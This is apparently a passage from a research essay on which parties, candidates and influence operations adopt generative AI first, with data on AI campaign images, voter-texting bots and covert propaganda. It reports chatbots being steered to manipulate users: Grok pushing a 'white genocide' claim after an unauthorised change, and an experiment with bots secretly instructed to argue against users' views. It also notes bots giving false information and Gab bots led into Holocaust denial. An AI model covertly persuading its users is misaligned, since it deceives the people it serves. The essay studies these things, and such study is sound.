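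However, most of the early outsiders, including the Green candidates, the Pirate Party and Howard Dean, were not fringe, so early use of AI by small or opposition parties would not show that extremists or sellers of false cures also adopt it early.

Rules can keep a party from using a medium it can afford. A single speech on German radio would have cost the Nazis little, but the government almost always kept them off the air until 1933. Belgium barred all candidates from paid online advertising until 2019. Once a capable AI model's files are public, there is no equivalent of a broadcasting licence to control who uses it, although platforms can still refuse advertisements or close accounts.

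Coughlin is the main exception to the rule that resources come before audiences, because he attracted a large audience first and it then gave him money. By the mid-1930s he was getting more than 10,000 letters a day, often with a small donation inside, and had hired over 100 clerks to handle them. Outsiders who build a large audience with cheap tools may soon have enough money to buy more expensive ones.

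## Who first used generative AI for campaign images and text?

The earliest case that researchers have dated is an image from the AfD in August 2022. *Generative AI and the German Far Right* (Hiller and Maristany de las Casas, 2025) attributes it to the member of parliament Norbert Kleinwächter in one passage and to the party's main account in another. Image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion had opened to the public only that summer, and generative AI costs so little that any party could have tried it as soon as it appeared.

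This doesn't show that the AfD was the first party to use AI. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas work for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which monitors extremism, and all 92 accounts in their sample belonged to the far right. Another party could have posted AI images earlier without appearing in their data. Histories of extremist bulletin boards have the same weakness.

By 2024 the AfD was using AI images routinely. Between May and October, they appeared in 23% of its main account's posts on X, 19% on Instagram and 17% on Facebook. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas also cite a newspaper investigation which found that the party often ordered AI content from Tannwald Media, an agency founded and owned by a well-known far-right figure. Any party with money might similarly buy AI content from professionals.

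The first use of AI for campaign text is harder to date, because a party can use it without telling anyone. Before the Dutch election of November 2023, a radio station asked every party in the lower house whether it planned to use AI. According to The Brussels Times' *ChatGPT helping Dutch BBB party with its election programme*, staff of the conservative Farmers–Citizens Movement (BBB) were using a tool based on ChatGPT to summarise their leader's contributions in parliament and suggest points for the programme. Volt, a small pro-European party, was also using AI. Neither party is fringe, and their early use is public only because they told a journalist.

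### Germany in 2025

Kruschinski and Votta (2026), in *Party Equalization or Normalization Through Visual Generative AI*, offer the best comparison between parties because they studied 37 parties using the same method. They collected 68,994 posts from more than 5,000 party accounts on Facebook and Instagram in the four weeks before the federal election of 23 February 2025. Sightengine, a commercial detector, estimated the probability that each image or video still was AI-made, and trained coders checked everything that scored 0.1 or more. The coders confirmed AI visuals in 945 posts from about 400 accounts.

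| Parties | Posts with AI visuals | All posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfD | 497 | 7,146 | 7.0% |
| Seven other major parties | 267 | 59,872 | 0.4% |
| 29 minor parties | 181 | 1,976 | 9.2% |

A major party here is one with at least five members in the federal parliament or a state parliament. The minor parties had the highest rate, but the AfD alone produced more than half of all AI posts.

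Kruschinski and Votta read the minor parties' high rate as support for the equalisation hypothesis. Low prices let small parties use AI images, but 22 of the 29 minor parties posted no AI visuals, and three posted 164 of the group's 181: the Party of Progress (88 of its 158 posts), the neo-Nazi party Die Heimat, formerly called the NPD (39 of 75), and the regionalist Bavaria Party (37 of 131). Without those three, the minor parties' rate falls to 1.1%. Some of the 22 posted fewer than ten times, so their lack of AI visuals means little, but one posted 566 times without using AI.

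The AfD also used AI differently from the other major parties. About 81% of its AI visuals looked like photographs, and 6.8% showed people as criminals or illegal immigrants, compared with 0.4% for the other parties. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas similarly found that far-right accounts used AI to show scenes they might have had no real pictures of, such as crimes by migrants.

*A new face of political advertising?* (Geise, Luther and colleagues, 2025) covered only the Instagram accounts of the main parties and their youth organisations, over the last six weeks of the same campaign. Coders judged 68 of 1,868 images to be AI-made. The AfD posted 39 of them, and nearly half of its posts on these accounts contained an AI-made image. Kruschinski and Votta found only 7% across all the AfD's accounts, including those of local branches and candidates. The party's head office was therefore probably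 keener on AI than its members were.

The Jusos, the youth organisation of the governing Social Democrats (SPD), posted 13 AI-generated images, the second-highest number in that study. The SPD's own account posted three at most. An embarrassing picture would probably do less damage to a youth organisation than to the chancellor's party, as Becker's theory would predict.

Posts with AI visuals in Kruschinski and Votta's data drew about 34% more likes, comments and shares than other posts. They found no difference in this gain between major and minor parties, and concluded that AI left the large parties' advantages intact. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial advantage for either group. The ratio of engagement on AI posts to engagement on other posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.62 to 1.65 times as large for minor parties as for major ones. The AI posts may also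 have covered angrier or more popular subjects, and engagement doesn't measure votes.

### France and the Netherlands

The French record covers two elections, so it gives some idea of how long outsiders kept their lead. *Artificial Elections* (Romano, Schueler and colleagues, 2024), by researchers from the non-profit AI Forensics, checked the websites and official accounts of 38 parties and coalitions from 1 May to 28 June 2024, a period that included campaigns for both the European Parliament and the National Assembly. The researchers first looked for visual signs of AI, then counted a post only if their online checking tools agreed.

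Researchers found 51 posts containing 25 different images. Reconquête, a small far-right party, published 33 of the posts. Many of these were probably the same images posted on three platforms. The anti-EU party Les Patriotes published nine, mostly by reposting its supporters' work. National Rally, the largest far-right party, published seven, and two other parties published one each. Renaissance, the party of President Emmanuel Macron, published none.

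The count understates National Rally's use, because the party also ran a separate campaign, "L'Europe Sans Eux" ("Europe without them"), whose accounts relied heavily on AI images. But National Rally's AI images appeared only in the European campaign, not in the parliamentary one that followed. The party may have stopped because it had a chance of governing and so had more to lose, but with so few posts, the change may also have been random.

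By the French municipal elections of March 2026, AI images had become ordinary. AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026) reports that they were increasingly replacing campaign material made by people. Parties now used cartoons as well as realistic pictures. The most prominent users were Reconquête and Renaissance, which had gone from no detected images to heavy use in under two years. AI Forensics places both on "the right and far right", but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts Renaissance as a centre party, and it was certainly an established one. A research brief, *L'IA dans les élections municipales 2026*, describes these as the first French local elections in which campaigns used generative AI on a massive scale, including for posters and summaries.

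In the Netherlands, the heaviest user of generative AI was Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom (PVV), a large party that had recently been in government. DutchReview's *Two right-wing PVV MPs caught creating fake AI images of opposition leader* reports that the PVV brought down its own coalition in 2025 and was nearly level with two rivals just before the election that followed. In August 2025, Wilders posted an AI image that put a young blonde woman, labelled "PVV", next to an older woman in a headscarf. More than 2,500 people complained to an anti-discrimination hotline, according to Dutch News' *Over 2,500 complaints made about Wilders’ “fascist” visuals* (2025). A party that gains from outrage might welcome the publicity, though most governing parties would dread such a reaction.

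The PVV was still the biggest producer in the municipal elections of March 2026, according to the University of Amsterdam's *New CampAIgn Tracker reveals 90% of AI election content has no label* (2026). Researchers monitored parties, candidates and selected commentators in 30 municipalities on four platforms, and flagged 192 posts with AI visuals in the first ten days. In Lelystad, PVV candidates posted 37 of the 46 AI items.

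Wilders's party had been slow to adopt Facebook and Twitter, perhaps because a controlling leader has more to fear from his colleagues' accounts than from AI images. But in Lelystad, it was local candidates who used AI.

### Candidates and their supporters in the United States

American data allow a comparison of candidates in and out of office within the same two parties. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, listed 12,977 candidates for offices from mayor to US senator between 2023 and 2025. They analysed text and images from whatever campaign websites, X accounts and archived emails they could find. They used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, for the text and GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, for the images. These tools flagged 7.6% of about 30,000 texts and 6.1% of about 105,000 images as AI-generated.

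The researchers then gave each candidate a score from 0 (no AI content) to 1 (all AI content). Average scores were low but rising. The average for state senate candidates, for example, rose from 0.055 in 2024 to 0.089 in 2025.

In a regression covering 6,285 Democratic and Republican candidates, incumbents scored about 20% lower than challengers on AI use, after controlling for funding, party, type of office and state law. Candidates at the 75th percentile of funding (about $238,000) scored 4% higher than those at the 25th (about $20,000), and Republicans scored 5% higher than Democrats. So even among mainstream candidates, those out of office tended to use somewhat more AI.

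The image results are less reliable than the text results. In a check on 340 images, half of them AI-made according to an earlier study, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the earlier labels for 78.3% of the images, missed AI in 16.5% and wrongly reported it in 5.2%. Since only half the images had no AI, it wrongly flagged about 10% of those. It flagged only 6.1% of the campaigns' images, so many of the flagged images could be ordinary photographs or graphics. Random errors would tend to hide a gap between incumbents and challengers, but errors could create a false gap if challengers' cheaper graphics look more artificial.

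The earlier study, *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025), covered the general public on X. The researchers used GPT-4o to examine about 2.5 million images in posts about the presidential election from July to September 2024, and a model they had trained themselves to examine 24.7 million texts. They classed about 12% of the images and 1.4% of the texts as AI-made. Roughly 10% of the people who shared AI images accounted for 80% of them. The accounts that posted the most AI content and got the most reposts were more likely to lean right, pay for X's premium service and behave like automated accounts.

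This right-wing lean among the heaviest spreaders contrasts with the tiny gap between Republican and Democratic candidates. The two studies used different tools and periods, but if the contrast is real, the right's lead in 2024 came more from its supporters than from its campaigns. In France, too, a supporter of leaving the EU made images that Les Patriotes reposted. But politicians can also be behind unofficial pages. Two PVV members of parliament were behind a Dutch Facebook page called "We will not press charges against Geert Wilders", according to DutchReview. EUobserver reported that the page drew 74 million views between June and October 2025 with AI content against minorities and the PVV's opponents. A study that counts only official accounts would miss such pages.

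Television gives the opposite impression because airtime is expensive. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, put spending on broadcasting AI ads in the 2026 American elections at nearly $80 million. That figure covers the cost of showing the ads, which AI doesn't reduce. A candidate with $20,000 can make the same video as a senator but can't buy as much airtime for it.

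### Labels, codes and laws

Established parties may have used AI less because they had promised to be open about it. Before the 2025 German election, several of them signed a fairness agreement promising to label AI content and not to impersonate anyone with it. The parties most likely to have signed were the major parties other than the AfD. Kruschinski and Votta found that these parties put some kind of label on only 36.7% of their AI visuals, though this was still far more than the AfD (4.0%) or the minor parties (4.4%).

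Geise and colleagues found no labels in the same election. The two studies probably disagree because their samples and definitions differ. Kruschinski and Votta covered thousands of local accounts and counted labels that Facebook or Instagram had added as well as the parties' own.

An earlier voluntary code of conduct, for the 2024 European elections, had even less effect. It allowed AI content only with a clear label, but Romano and colleagues found no label from either the party or the platform on any of the 51 French posts. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online disinformation, found right-wing parties using AI images across Europe in that campaign, including a far-right European party group that had signed the code. In 2026, labels were still missing from most AI posts by French parties and from about 90% of those in the Dutch municipal campaign. All these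 counts predate August 2026, when the EU's AI Act would begin to require labels, according to Fabio Votta, the Dutch project's coordinator.

American candidates almost never disclosed their use of AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues searched the text of thousands of campaign pages and found only one statement that a site contained AI content. They also checked 505 posts on X with images that the detector had flagged. None had a label, though some of the images may not have been made with AI.

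Candidates have a reason not to disclose that they use AI. In an experiment that Gueorguieva and colleagues cite, voters who saw an AI disclosure rated the candidate as less authentic and less trustworthy. A party that keeps a promise to label its AI images is therefore at a disadvantage to rivals that don't label theirs, and it has less reason to use AI in the first place. Labeling codes could widen a fringe party's lead in using AI, because they bind only the parties that care about being caught breaking them.

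Laws could in principle apply to everyone. Between 2019 and 2025, 26 American states passed laws on AI in elections. Texas and Minnesota banned certain deceptive uses. The other 24 required labels, and most of them did so only for deceptive material. These laws would usually not cover a cheerful AI picture of a candidate with a dog.

Gueorguieva and colleagues tested whether the laws mattered by comparing candidates in the same state before and after its law took effect, adjusting for changes that affected all states in a given year. They found no clear difference across all offices. The estimate was −0.018 on roughly the same scale as the scores, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.059 to 0.023.

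Candidates for Congress appeared to be an exception, scoring 0.035 lower under a state law (interval −0.064 to −0.005). That would be a large effect, since the average candidate for the US House scored only 0.062 in 2024. But the estimate for state offices was nearly as big, at −0.026, so the data do not show that federal candidates responded differently. The before-and-after comparison also relies on very little data, because the paper lists 938 federal candidates for 2024 but only 18 for 2023 and 2025 combined. Gueorguieva and colleagues caution that the difference is not evidence that the laws changed anyone's behaviour.

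In India, fear of legal trouble and embarrassment seems to have affected the style of AI content more than the amount. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with people who make political content in India and people who defend against propaganda in Taiwan. The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade, and they often made their use of AI obvious because a hidden fake carried more legal and reputational risk. Consultants who expect to work for another party at the next election have good reason to prefer flattering content to forgeries. Gueorguieva and colleagues mention two of the study's categories, "soft fakes", which are deliberately and obviously artificial, and "deep roasts", which mock an opponent. The defenders in Taiwan worried less about single convincing fakes than about attempts to make certain messages look more widespread than they were.

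### What the detectors miss

Nearly all these studies count only AI use that someone could recognise in public. A campaign that uses AI to draft speeches, choose which voters to contact or test slogans may leave no public evidence of it. Large, professional campaigns do more of that work than small ones, so the counts may understate their use of AI.

American spending records support this suspicion. Gueorguieva and colleagues found 129 candidates in their data who had reported paying for AI tools. The most common tools were Prompt.io (for texting voters), Calltime AI (for fundraising calls), Grammarly (for writing) and Otter (for transcription). Only four candidates had paid for a tool that makes images, video or audio. The detectors found no AI content from about half of the 129. The spending records are also incomplete, because candidates don't report using free tools and consultants need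 not mention AI on their bills.

Detectors can also fail on images. In a test by Kruschinski and Votta, Sightengine missed about 18% of AI images at a threshold of 0.1. When Geise and colleagues ran the same detector on images that their coders considered AI-made, the median score was only 0.02, so more than half would have fallen below that threshold. Either the detector performed much worse on those images or the coders mistook other images for AI-made ones, and there is no independent record to check.

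Detectors seem to make more mistakes when slogans and logos are printed over an image, or when AI elements are mixed with real photographs. A party with good designers probably does more of this. But the AfD's rate in Germany was about 16 times that of the other major parties. For detection errors alone to explain that gap, the researchers would have had to catch all of the AfD's AI visuals and only one in 16 of the others'. If they caught all of the AfD's and half of the others', the AfD's true rate would still be about eight times as high.

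Uneven detection could much more easily explain the American gap. Suppose incumbents and challengers used AI equally, but incumbents had staff to rewrite the drafts. If the detectors caught 90% of the challengers' AI content and 72% of the incumbents', incumbents would appear to use 20% less AI, which is the gap Gueorguieva and colleagues found.

The far right's lead in public AI images in Germany is probably real, but nobody knows who leads in less visible uses. Image counts would also have missed the BBB's programme. Volt was using AI in the Netherlands in 2023 but had no AI visuals in the German data for 2025, though the two national parties may work differently.

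### Radical, small or out of office?

Many early users were radical, small and in opposition, so it is hard to tell which of these traits mattered. Parties with only one or two of them are more useful for answering that question. In the table, "in office" means taking part in the national government, and "large" means having a substantial group in the national parliament or the European Parliament.

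| Party and campaign | Radical right | Large | In office | AI images found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPD, Germany 2025 | no | yes | yes | 0.3% of posts |
| CDU/CSU, Germany 2025 | no | yes | no | 0.3% of posts |
| AfD, Germany 2025 | yes | yes | no | 7.0% of posts |
| Die Heimat, Germany 2025 | yes | no | no | 52% of posts |
| Party of Progress, Germany 2025 | no | no | no | 56% of posts |
| Renaissance, France 2024 | no | yes | yes | none |
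| National Rally, France 2024 | yes | yes | no | 7 of 51 AI posts |
| Reconquête, France 2024 | yes | no | no | 33 of 51 AI posts |
| Lega, Italy 2024 | yes | yes | yes | some, number unknown |
| PVV, Netherlands 2025–26 | yes | yes | until 2025 | most of any party |

Being out of office explains little of the difference in AI use between German parties. The conservative CDU/CSU was the main opposition party and used AI as rarely as the governing SPD did. The American results suggest that being in opposition has some effect, but the 20% difference there is far smaller than the AfD's lead. Being in office also didn't keep radical parties from using AI. Matteo Salvini was Italy's deputy prime minister when his party, the Lega, used AI images without a watermark in its 2024 European campaign, according to an investigation that Romano and colleagues cite.

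Small size doesn't explain AI use by itself either, since 22 minor German parties used no AI visuals. But it may increase use among parties already willing to use AI, since Reconquête and Die Heimat relied on it more heavily than their larger counterparts. The Party of Progress, which promised "fresh, new & orange" politics, is the clearest case of a small party outside the radical right that used AI heavily. AI probably gave it posters it could not otherwise have afforded.

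Radical views in general don't predict AI use. Kruschinski and Votta found no AI visuals from three small German far-left parties, the MLPD, the DKP and the SGP. In France, AI Forensics found nothing from the far left in 2024 and one instance from the Communist Party in 2026. The pattern is therefore specific to the radical right, which had a particular use for the tool. A party that warns of a threatening future, or of crimes that no one photographed, gains more from invented pictures than a party that wants to show its candidate visiting a factory.

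The reputation theory of adoption fits these results best. The major German parties reported campaign budgets of between €6 million and €28 million, so mainstream parties could easily have paid for AI images, and something other than cost must explain their restraint. The results do not fit well with the theory that parties with a modern self-image adopt early. The German Greens used AI in 0.3% of their posts, no more than the conservatives, although the liberal FDP had the highest rate among the mainstream parties in the federal parliament, at 1.0%.

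Reputation would also explain why an established party catches up once disapproval fades, as Renaissance appears to have done between 2024 and 2026. In Germany, the large mainstream parties had barely begun using generative AI by February 2025, two and a half years after the AfD's first known AI image.

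## Who uses AI to hold conversations or run false accounts?

The radical right leads in the use of public AI images, but the earliest known users of persuasive chatbots and AI-assisted false accounts are more mixed. In the United States, candidates with little chance of winning tried talking bots first, and better-funded groups then used them on a larger scale. Media companies, states and the contractors they hire ran the false accounts. Extremists have also built chatbots, but there is little evidence about who uses them.

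### Texting bots in the 2026 midterms

In AI texting, a person usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when a voter replies. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes several firms that sell this service. One of them, Convos, launched in 2025 and worked with ten campaigns that year. By July 2026, Convos had signed up roughly half of the 100 or more campaigns it wanted for the midterm elections, and another firm, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts that year.

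Nobody knows how many campaigns use such bots, partly because clients don't want publicity. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that some candidates want to protect a trade secret, and that it is still unclear what the public will think of the tool.

Ace Parsi, a Democrat running against a Republican incumbent in heavily Republican West Virginia, did talk about using the bots. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), Parsi calls himself "personally pretty against AI" and has drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people don't want. He said using the bots was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. His case fits the theory that outsiders adopt a tool because they gain more from it, and it shows that someone who dislikes AI may adopt it anyway.

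The largest documented client is Defend Our Courts, a political action committee that had earlier raised $5 million for three judges in Pennsylvania. It hired Convos to help the liberal judge Chris Taylor win a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court in April 2026. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that the committee texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Taylor's own campaign said it couldn't control what outside groups did. A candidate can therefore benefit from a bot while someone else takes the blame if it goes wrong, which gives established actors less reason to hold back.

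Experts interviewed by NPR think Republicans are adopting AI faster than Democrats. If they are right, that counts against Karpf's theory that the party out of power innovates, since the Republicans held the White House. Eric Wilson, who trains Republican campaigners, thinks Democrats hesitate because their side cares more about the main objections to AI, which are its effects on jobs and the environment. But he and Santalucia were giving impressions, and the American study of candidates' AI content found only a tiny gap between the parties.

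Older texting companies are more reluctant than the newcomers to let AI text with voters. Scale to Win, which serves progressive groups, told NPR that the risks outweigh the benefits, because a bot may give false information or be led into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice. The head of Peerly, another older firm, called it unethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters. Both firms would also lose business if bots replaced the volunteers who use their software.

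### Do the bots persuade anyone?

Some campaigns use the bots mainly to listen. Parsi said he wanted people to "feel seen and listened to", and the vendors promise campaigns a detailed record of voters' worries. Others openly seek votes, and Deseret News (2026) describes Convos's texts as an attempt to start conversations that win support for a candidate.

A bot that only answers questions can still persuade, because the campaign chooses the material it draws on. The Wisconsin bot introduced itself as a virtual assistant and invited questions about Taylor's record "and why it matters". It used only data from Defend Our Courts, so voters who asked about her record got her supporters' account of it.

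No published evidence shows that these bots changed votes. Taylor won easily, but nobody compared the people who got the texts with similar people who didn't. The vendors count messages and conversations, which measure activity rather than persuasion.

Even the reply rates are hard to interpret. Just over 10,000 of the 1.1 million people in Wisconsin replied, or about 0.9%. Santalucia claims that 5–10% of people respond to his firm's texts, and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more messages. He also says that 2.5 million texts produced 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1%. These figures are compatible if each text went to a different person and "conversation" means an exchange of ten or more messages, since his percentages imply 12,500 to 50,000 such exchanges.

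A rough calculation shows how much a low reply rate limits the average effect of these texts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a conversation with an AI moved people's views on British policies by about 13 points on a 0 to 100 scale, compared with a chat about something neutral. If the 0.9% of recipients in Wisconsin who replied had all had equally effective conversations, the average shift among everyone who got a text would have been about 0.12 points. The true figure was probably lower, because people in the experiment had agreed to take part and typically talked for 14 minutes, while a voter who texts back one question has a much shorter exchange.

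People who don't reply to a campaign's chatbot may matter too. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a campaign's plan to contact voters. The plan used either a human or a chatbot, either to inform or to persuade. In both countries, people found the chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom to decide for themselves. They also expected less good to come of it, were more inclined to avoid future contact, and thought worse of the organisation behind it. Of the six outcomes measured, only willingness to take part was not consistently worse with the chatbot.

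These participants only read a description, so they might react more mildly to a real, helpful bot. But about 99% of the people Defend Our Courts texted saw that a virtual assistant had contacted them and never had the conversation meant to persuade them. A small loss of trust among them could cancel out a large gain among the 10,000 who did.

NPR reports that North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose a bot in its first message. Someone who runs a bot under a false human name therefore avoids, unless caught, the full AI penalty that a law-abiding campaign faces.

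### Candidate bots before 2026

Campaigners were interested in chatbots before generative AI. Mann (2020), in *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?*, studied them as a way to get people to vote. In 2022 a Danish artist collective used an AI model to found the Synthetic Party and write its policy goals, though Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025) calls the party more of an art project than a popular movement.

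The first known candidate to use generative AI to phone voters was Shamaine Daniels, a Pennsylvania Democrat seeking to unseat Republican congressman Scott Perry. By December 2023 her bot, Ashley, had called thousands of likely primary voters, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Pa. congressional candidate became the first in the world* (2023). Swenson reports in *Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment* that in a test the bot described Daniels's positions accurately but gave false information when the conversation went off topic. Daniels's spokesperson, Joe Bachman, told the Associated Press in a story carried by infonews.ca that some voters talked to Ashley at length, while many gave one-word answers, as people do with a bank's automated line.

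The next prominent case had richer backers. In January 2024, Silicon Valley supporters paid for a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a Democratic congressman challenging President Biden for the party's nomination. Despite their money and contacts, they depended on OpenAI's technology to run the bot, and OpenAI suspended the developer's account because its rules barred political campaigning.

Later that year Bentley Hensel, an independent candidate in Virginia, built a chatbot called DonBot to stand in for the Democratic incumbent, Don Beyer, if Beyer didn't come to a debate (KSL's *Virginia congressional candidate creates AI chatbot as debate stand-in for incumbent*). The press coverage probably helped Hensel more than the bot's arguments could.

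Daniels, Phillips and Hensel were all trying to defeat better-placed opponents, and none of them was fringe. Organisations with more money then adopted the method. Joe Bachman seems to be the same consultant who later co-founded Defend Our Courts. The work grew from thousands of calls for a congressional challenger to more than a million texts in a statewide race. Howard Dean's staff had spread their methods similarly after 2004. But bots are still useful to insurgents. Deseret News reports that Zohran Mamdani used chatbots to organise volunteers and attract influencers when he ran for mayor of New York against the wishes of his party's establishment.

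### When the persuader owns the chatbot

A company with a popular chatbot can reach the people who already use it, without having to text strangers. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated topics such as baseball or sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions. The change exposed a larger audience to a fringe claim than extremist websites reach.

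Grok's users noticed immediately. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot's owner could influence users more discreetly. They built their own chatbot service, recruited 3,160 American voters and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others used an ordinary version. At the end, some users of the ordinary version had one conversation with a bot that openly argued against their view.

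Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question as a vote on a $1,500 monthly payment. By that measure, the hidden campaign gained about 1 percentage point and the open conversation gained 21.

The main obstacle was finding a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the participants with the secretly instructed bot had been in a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to the service, which raised the share to 60% by the end of the study.

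But lack of exposure is only part of the explanation. A passing remark, even made two or three times, is much less persuasive than an argument. If the hidden campaign affected only the 60% who encountered it, it moved them by about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034 divided by 0.6), still less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation.

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to provoke a consumer backlash. They gave persuasion a good chance of working by choosing a subject on which few people have firm views and paying participants to have at least ten conversations a week. But an owner with hundreds of millions of users might be satisfied with a shift of one percentage point. The estimate for that imaginary vote ranges from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of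 3.7, so the experiment can't rule out an effect large enough to decide a close election.

### Covert operations

Influence operations used AI to generate faces for fake accounts several years before they could use it to write convincing text. In December 2019 Facebook removed hundreds of accounts, pages and groups that it linked to The BL, a pro-Trump outlet. Facebook said the outlet was connected to the publisher of the *Epoch Times*, which the publisher denied. Some of the accounts had AI-generated faces as profile pictures. About 55 million accounts followed at least one of the network's pages, but the network had spent millions of dollars on Facebook advertising, so the faces can't account for much of its audience.

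The best measurement of what AI text does for a propagandist comes from DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. Morgan Wack and colleagues found that after the site switched to AI-assisted writing in September 2023, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. AI therefore made propaganda easier to produce without making each article more persuasive. The article counts don't show whether more people read the site.

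Contractors who sell such campaigns also adopted AI early. OpenAI's first announced removals of influence operations, in May 2024, included an Israeli political marketing firm and networks from Russia, China and Iran. None of the operations relied on AI alone. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said in a report carried by LAist that AI helps with volume and translation but does not solve the main problem of getting the material in front of people in a credible way.

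A contractor's clients may be mainstream. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes "High Five", an operation in which a marketing company in the Philippines produced comments praising the country's president. In April 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described a commercial service that had run more than 100 invented personas on Facebook and X for clients with different political aims. The operators wanted steady contact with real users, and none of their posts went viral.

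In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University published an account of leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with ties to the state. The documents describe an AI system for tailored propaganda, work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan, and profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy disputed the account. Such documents are good evidence of what a company wanted to sell but weak evidence of what it achieved, because contractors have an incentive to exaggerate.

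The furthest-reaching operation OpenAI has exposed used AI mainly for office work. In October 2026 the company banned Russian accounts behind the Social Research Center, a supposed research platform in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the center's local employees wrote much of its published research themselves and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operation mostly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, and some of its work seemed designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

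In most cases OpenAI saw the operators using ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, not material for the public. Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) also leads with the operatives updating their bosses. The operators also used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the second-highest level on its six-level impact scale and the highest it has yet given to an operation it disrupted.

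Like GoLaxy's papers, these reports to a boss are poor evidence of success because people wrote them about their own work. The denials and fact-checks, which other people wrote, are better evidence.

The Iranian accounts that OpenAI banned at the same time were part of an operation that invented seven journalists. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names, and one of the outlets had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. Human editors had accepted these articles, which may have found readers. The operators also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments, which AI could do alone, but the comments attracted few likes or replies. OpenAI concluded that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

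Other operations from 2026 appear to have reached fewer people. In June OpenAI described accounts from China that tried to stir up opposition to American data centres, but found no sign that the campaign had spread much beyond those accounts. OpenAI needs those data centres, so it isn't a neutral judge of campaigns against them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that in August the company banned Russian accounts promoting a self-described expert community in Israel.

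### What company reports leave out

Nearly all the evidence on these operations comes from the companies whose products the operators used. Each company can see only its own customers and reports only those it catches, so it can miss some of what an actor does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes an operation that OpenAI shut down in 2024 and another, exposed by Anthropic the following year, that OpenAI linked to the same actor. Investigators could make the connection only because both companies published what they had found. Someone who moves to an open-weight model on a private computer no longer appears in such reports.

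The reports also began only around early 2024, when OpenAI says it became the first AI laboratory to publish any (OpenAI, 2025). An operation that used a language model in 2022 and then stopped would probably have left no public trace.

OpenAI's reports may also be politically biased. The company presents them as support for efforts by the US and allied governments to counter abuse by their adversaries. Russia, China and Iran account for most of the operations listed, and they may well be the heaviest users. But a company with that aim is less likely to expose an operation by the US or British government, both of which, as Barnes noted, also run them.

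Political campaigns are missing for another reason. A party that has ChatGPT draft a hundred replies for its volunteers to post under their own names looks almost the same as any other office customer.

### Chatbots for extremists

In January 2024, Gab, a small social network that took in extremists expelled from larger platforms, gave its users a collection of AI characters, including Adolf Hitler. Journalists got some of the bots to deny the Holocaust. Gab's founder, Andrew Torba, had a motive similar to Louis Beam's in the 1980s. He had argued for years that his movement needed its own AI because the large companies' models were biased against it.

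Gab's Hitler bot appeared early, about three months before WHO's generative health assistant and within weeks of Daniels's phone caller. Gab did not need the best technology, since a developer can give an existing model new instructions in an afternoon. Gab also had no reputation among the general public to protect.

Monitors have described what these bots say in much more detail than who uses them. There seems to be no reliable published count of their regular users or measurement of whether the bots change anyone's mind. The audience is probably small, because people have to go to Gab to find the bots. Most users are probably already convinced, as David Goldman thought visitors to extremist websites were in the 1990s.

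That would limit recruitment, but the bots could still do harm, because a small audience can include violent people, as Stormfront's did. A chatbot could encourage an isolated sympathiser endlessly and at any hour, while a forum can do so only when other members are awake and interested. This is a reason to watch the bots, though so far it is conjecture.

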